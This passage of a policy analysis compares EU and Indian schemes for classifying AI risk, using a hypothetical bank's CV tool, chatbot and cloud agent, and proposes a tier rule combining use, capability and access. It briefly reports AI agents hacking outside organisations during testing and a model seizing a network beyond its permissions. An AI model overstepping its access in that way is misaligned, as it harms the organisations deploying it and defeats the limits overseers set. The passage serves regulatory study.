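| Criteria | Intended purpose, product law and a list of uses | Training compute, capabilities and reach | Severity of an incident, autonomy, data and reversibility |
| Who decides | The provider, though an authority can overrule it | The provider notifies, and the Commission can also designate a model | Presumably each organisation |
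| Bans | Nine practices | None by category, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | None in Business Standard's report |
| Legal force | Binding, with most high-risk duties from December 2027 | Binding, and enforceable since August 2026 | Hindustan Times found no stated legal basis, start date or consequences |
| What the category triggers | Design requirements and a conformity assessment | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The depth, frequency and independence of the audit, documentation and monitoring |
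| How the rules change | The Commission can add uses in eight areas, and anything broader needs a new law | The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act | CERT-In can presumably issue a new version |

The Indian scheme should be easier to update. CERT-In's website already lists a second version of its technical guidelines on bills of materials, which are inventories of what a product contains. If agents began to cause a new kind of damage, CERT-In could add a factor to its scheme and issue a revised version just as readily. The EU would have to pass a law to add the cloud agent to its list, because the agent is outside all eight areas. The drawbacks of the Indian approach are that companies can't rely on the rules staying the same and that nobody has to vote on a change.

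Published comparisons focus on legal force. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, calls India's AI governance framework a "soft-law paradigm", meaning that it relies on guidance without direct penalties, and contrasts it with prescriptive regulation. *India AI Governance Guidelines* fits that description, since it consists of seven principles, called sutras, and recommendations for new institutions, including an AI safety institute and a committee of technical and policy experts.

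The contrast is accurate but exaggerates the practical difference in December 2026. The bank has no binding duty under either scheme to audit its CV tool this year, because the EU's requirements haven't started and India's carry no stated penalty. Some of India's rules are also firmer than "soft law" suggests, such as the six-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which repeats a legal duty from 2022. The EU's duties for the model's developer, unlike its requirements for the CV tool, are already in force.

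India's policy has also changed direction more than once, so it is hard to describe as the opposite of the EU's. Carnegie India reports that in April 2023 the government told Parliament it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, its IT ministry published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems", wording much like the EU's. According to IANS, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said in July 2026 that India had exchanged notes with the EU and the US-led Pax Silica initiative on what AI regulation could look like.

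India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wants to combine law with technical measures. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law". Aryan also reports that the government will choose a panel of startups and other companies that can bid for AI projects in central and state departments. If the government required panel members to follow CERT-In's guidelines, the four tiers would bind those companies in practice, but Aryan mentions no such condition.

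The government has also tasked an official AI governance body with sorting AI uses into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The criteria include how ready the data, skills and laws are, and how well workers could adjust. The CV tool might be ready to deploy under those criteria and still need a close security audit, so one system could fall into two Indian categories.

### Arguments for sorting by capability

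Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, which is the main reason for grading what it can do. The developer of the bank's model, for example, could not have known that one customer would use it to rank job applicants and delete databases.

The cloud agent only partly supports the argument. If an administrator told it to cut server costs, it might delete a backup that nobody had mentioned. The bank couldn't have predicted that exact action, but it could have listed the agent's permissions and noticed that they included the backups. The argument is weaker still for the CV tool and the chatbot, because the bank built each for a known purpose and can limit what it does.

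Capability testing also requires foresight. If nobody thought to test whether a model could manipulate bank customers into taking out loans, its grade would not reflect a strong ability to do so.

Some harms also begin before there is a product, when a scheme that sorts only products has nothing to classify. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have hacked outside organisations while still being tested, and a thief could steal a model before its release. This is probably the best argument for classifying models separately, and the Indian tiers don't address these cases.

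But a fault can start in the model and be unrelated to its capability. If the model gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names, the bank's CV tool will probably do the same, and so will other companies' tools that use the model. A test of hacking ability would not reveal this bias. This is a reason to audit models for bias, including mediocre ones.

Testing a model once can also be cheaper than testing every product built on it. Suppose a thorough test of a model's hacking ability costs €2 million, and companies have built 1,000 products on that model. Testing each product separately for €100,000 would cost €100 million, or 50 times as much.

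The actual saving depends on what the product's auditor needs to know. The result would be very useful for the cloud agent, because a hijacked agent could use the model's hacking skills against the rest of the bank. For the chatbot, it would help the auditor decide how carefully to check the connection to customers' accounts. For the CV tool, it would be almost no use, and the auditor would still have to compare how the tool ranks men and women.

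### Arguments for sorting by use

The best argument for sorting by use is that the harm depends on the setting. The bank's model can keep one person from getting a job interview, reveal another's spending or delete everybody's records, depending on which product it is in. The setting can matter even within one product. If the cloud agent deleted everything on a copy of the bank's servers filled with invented customers, the bank would lose only an afternoon's work.

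This argument applies less well to the model that nobody has yet put in a product. The model has no customers, permissions or purpose, so regulators sorting strictly by use would have to ignore it or guess its use. EU lawmakers faced this problem and gave models a separate chapter in the AI Act.

A system can also violate people's rights without being very capable. Austria's system for scoring unemployed people was far simpler than a modern language model, but it still rated women lower than men. The bank's CV tool could do similar harm even if its model showed no dangerous capabilities in any test, so a scheme that examined only the most capable models would miss it.

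The same is partly true of the cloud agent. A simple script with administrator rights can delete a database by mistake, so using a weak model would not make the agent safe. But a weak model probably couldn't find a security hole and get into a server that the bank had closed to it. Capability therefore matters more for attacks that go beyond the agent's permissions than for accidents within them.

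The remaining argument is that capability thresholds go out of date as ordinary models catch up with them. The rule that recruitment is a high-risk use doesn't need adjusting every time someone releases a better model, because the CV tool will affect people's careers in much the same way in ten years.

Lists of uses also become outdated, as the cloud agent shows. The EU negotiated most of its list before companies gave AI agents control of their servers, and the list still has no entry for such agents. An outdated list is harder to notice than an outdated threshold, because developers complain about the cost when a threshold covers too many models, while companies that benefit when a list omits a dangerous use have no reason to mention it.

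The Indian factors avoid some of this ageing because they don't name particular uses or amounts of computing power. A factor such as reversibility will still make sense for systems nobody has invented yet. But assessors have to make more judgements, so two careful assessors could give the bank different tiers.

### Combining use and capability

The EU AI Act already sorts applications by use and models by capability. Mökander and colleagues' proposal similarly separates models from applications. India may be moving in the same direction, because the framework its policymakers want for frontier models could become a separate track alongside CERT-In's tiers. Hindustan Times reported that India's consultation paper was delayed amid global concerns over AI and encryption. Those concerns are about what models can do, so they could lead the government to give capability more weight.

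Separate tracks can still miss a danger that arises from putting a particular model in a particular product. The cloud agent's model is examined closely in the EU, but the Act doesn't require anyone to examine what the model could do with the bank's administrator rights.

A regulator could deal with this by giving each product three ratings from 1 to 4. *U* is the harm its use could do, including accidents and data leaks. *C* is the capability of its model. *A* is its access, meaning the tools, networks and permissions it could use to do damage. The product's tier would then be

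*T* = max(*U*, min(*C*, *A*))

The smaller of *C* and *A* is used because a dangerous ability matters only as far as the product can use it. The tier is the larger of that number and *U*, so a harmful use still gets a high tier when the model is weak. *U* could be based on CERT-In's factors, with a minimum of 3 for anything on the EU's high-risk list.

| System | *U* | *C* | *A* | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
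| CV tool | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Chatbot | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Chatbot that can run code inside the bank's network | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The same code-running chatbot with a weak model | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud agent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cloud agent with a weak model | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The rule changes the chatbot's tier only when the chatbot has both a very capable model and the means to use that ability. It also keeps the CV tool at tier 3 if the bank deletes applications after ranking them, whereas deleting them lowered the tool's tier under the Indian factors alone. The model has no *U* or *A* until it is in a product, so it would still need its own track.

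Access is the hardest of the three to rate because a capable model may get past the limits set in its configuration. GPT-6.2 Astra started its test without a login for the company's domains and still took control of the network. The bank's chatbot is configured only to read accounts and block lost cards, but with a model that capable, a tester should try to get the chatbot past those limits before the bank relies on them to give it a low rating. The CV tool deserves a 1 only if someone has confirmed that it can't do anything except return a score.

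The bank would also have to find out *C* from the developer. It can use the EU rule on written agreements with suppliers to ask about the model inside its CV tool, where hacking ability hardly matters. The bank most needs *C* for its cloud agent, but the rule doesn't cover the agent because it isn't high-risk.

In India, the technical guidelines on CERT-In's website include one kind of inventory specifically for AI. If the bank kept such an inventory for each product, an auditor in Mumbai could see that all three contain the same model. The auditor would still need test results to know what the model can do.
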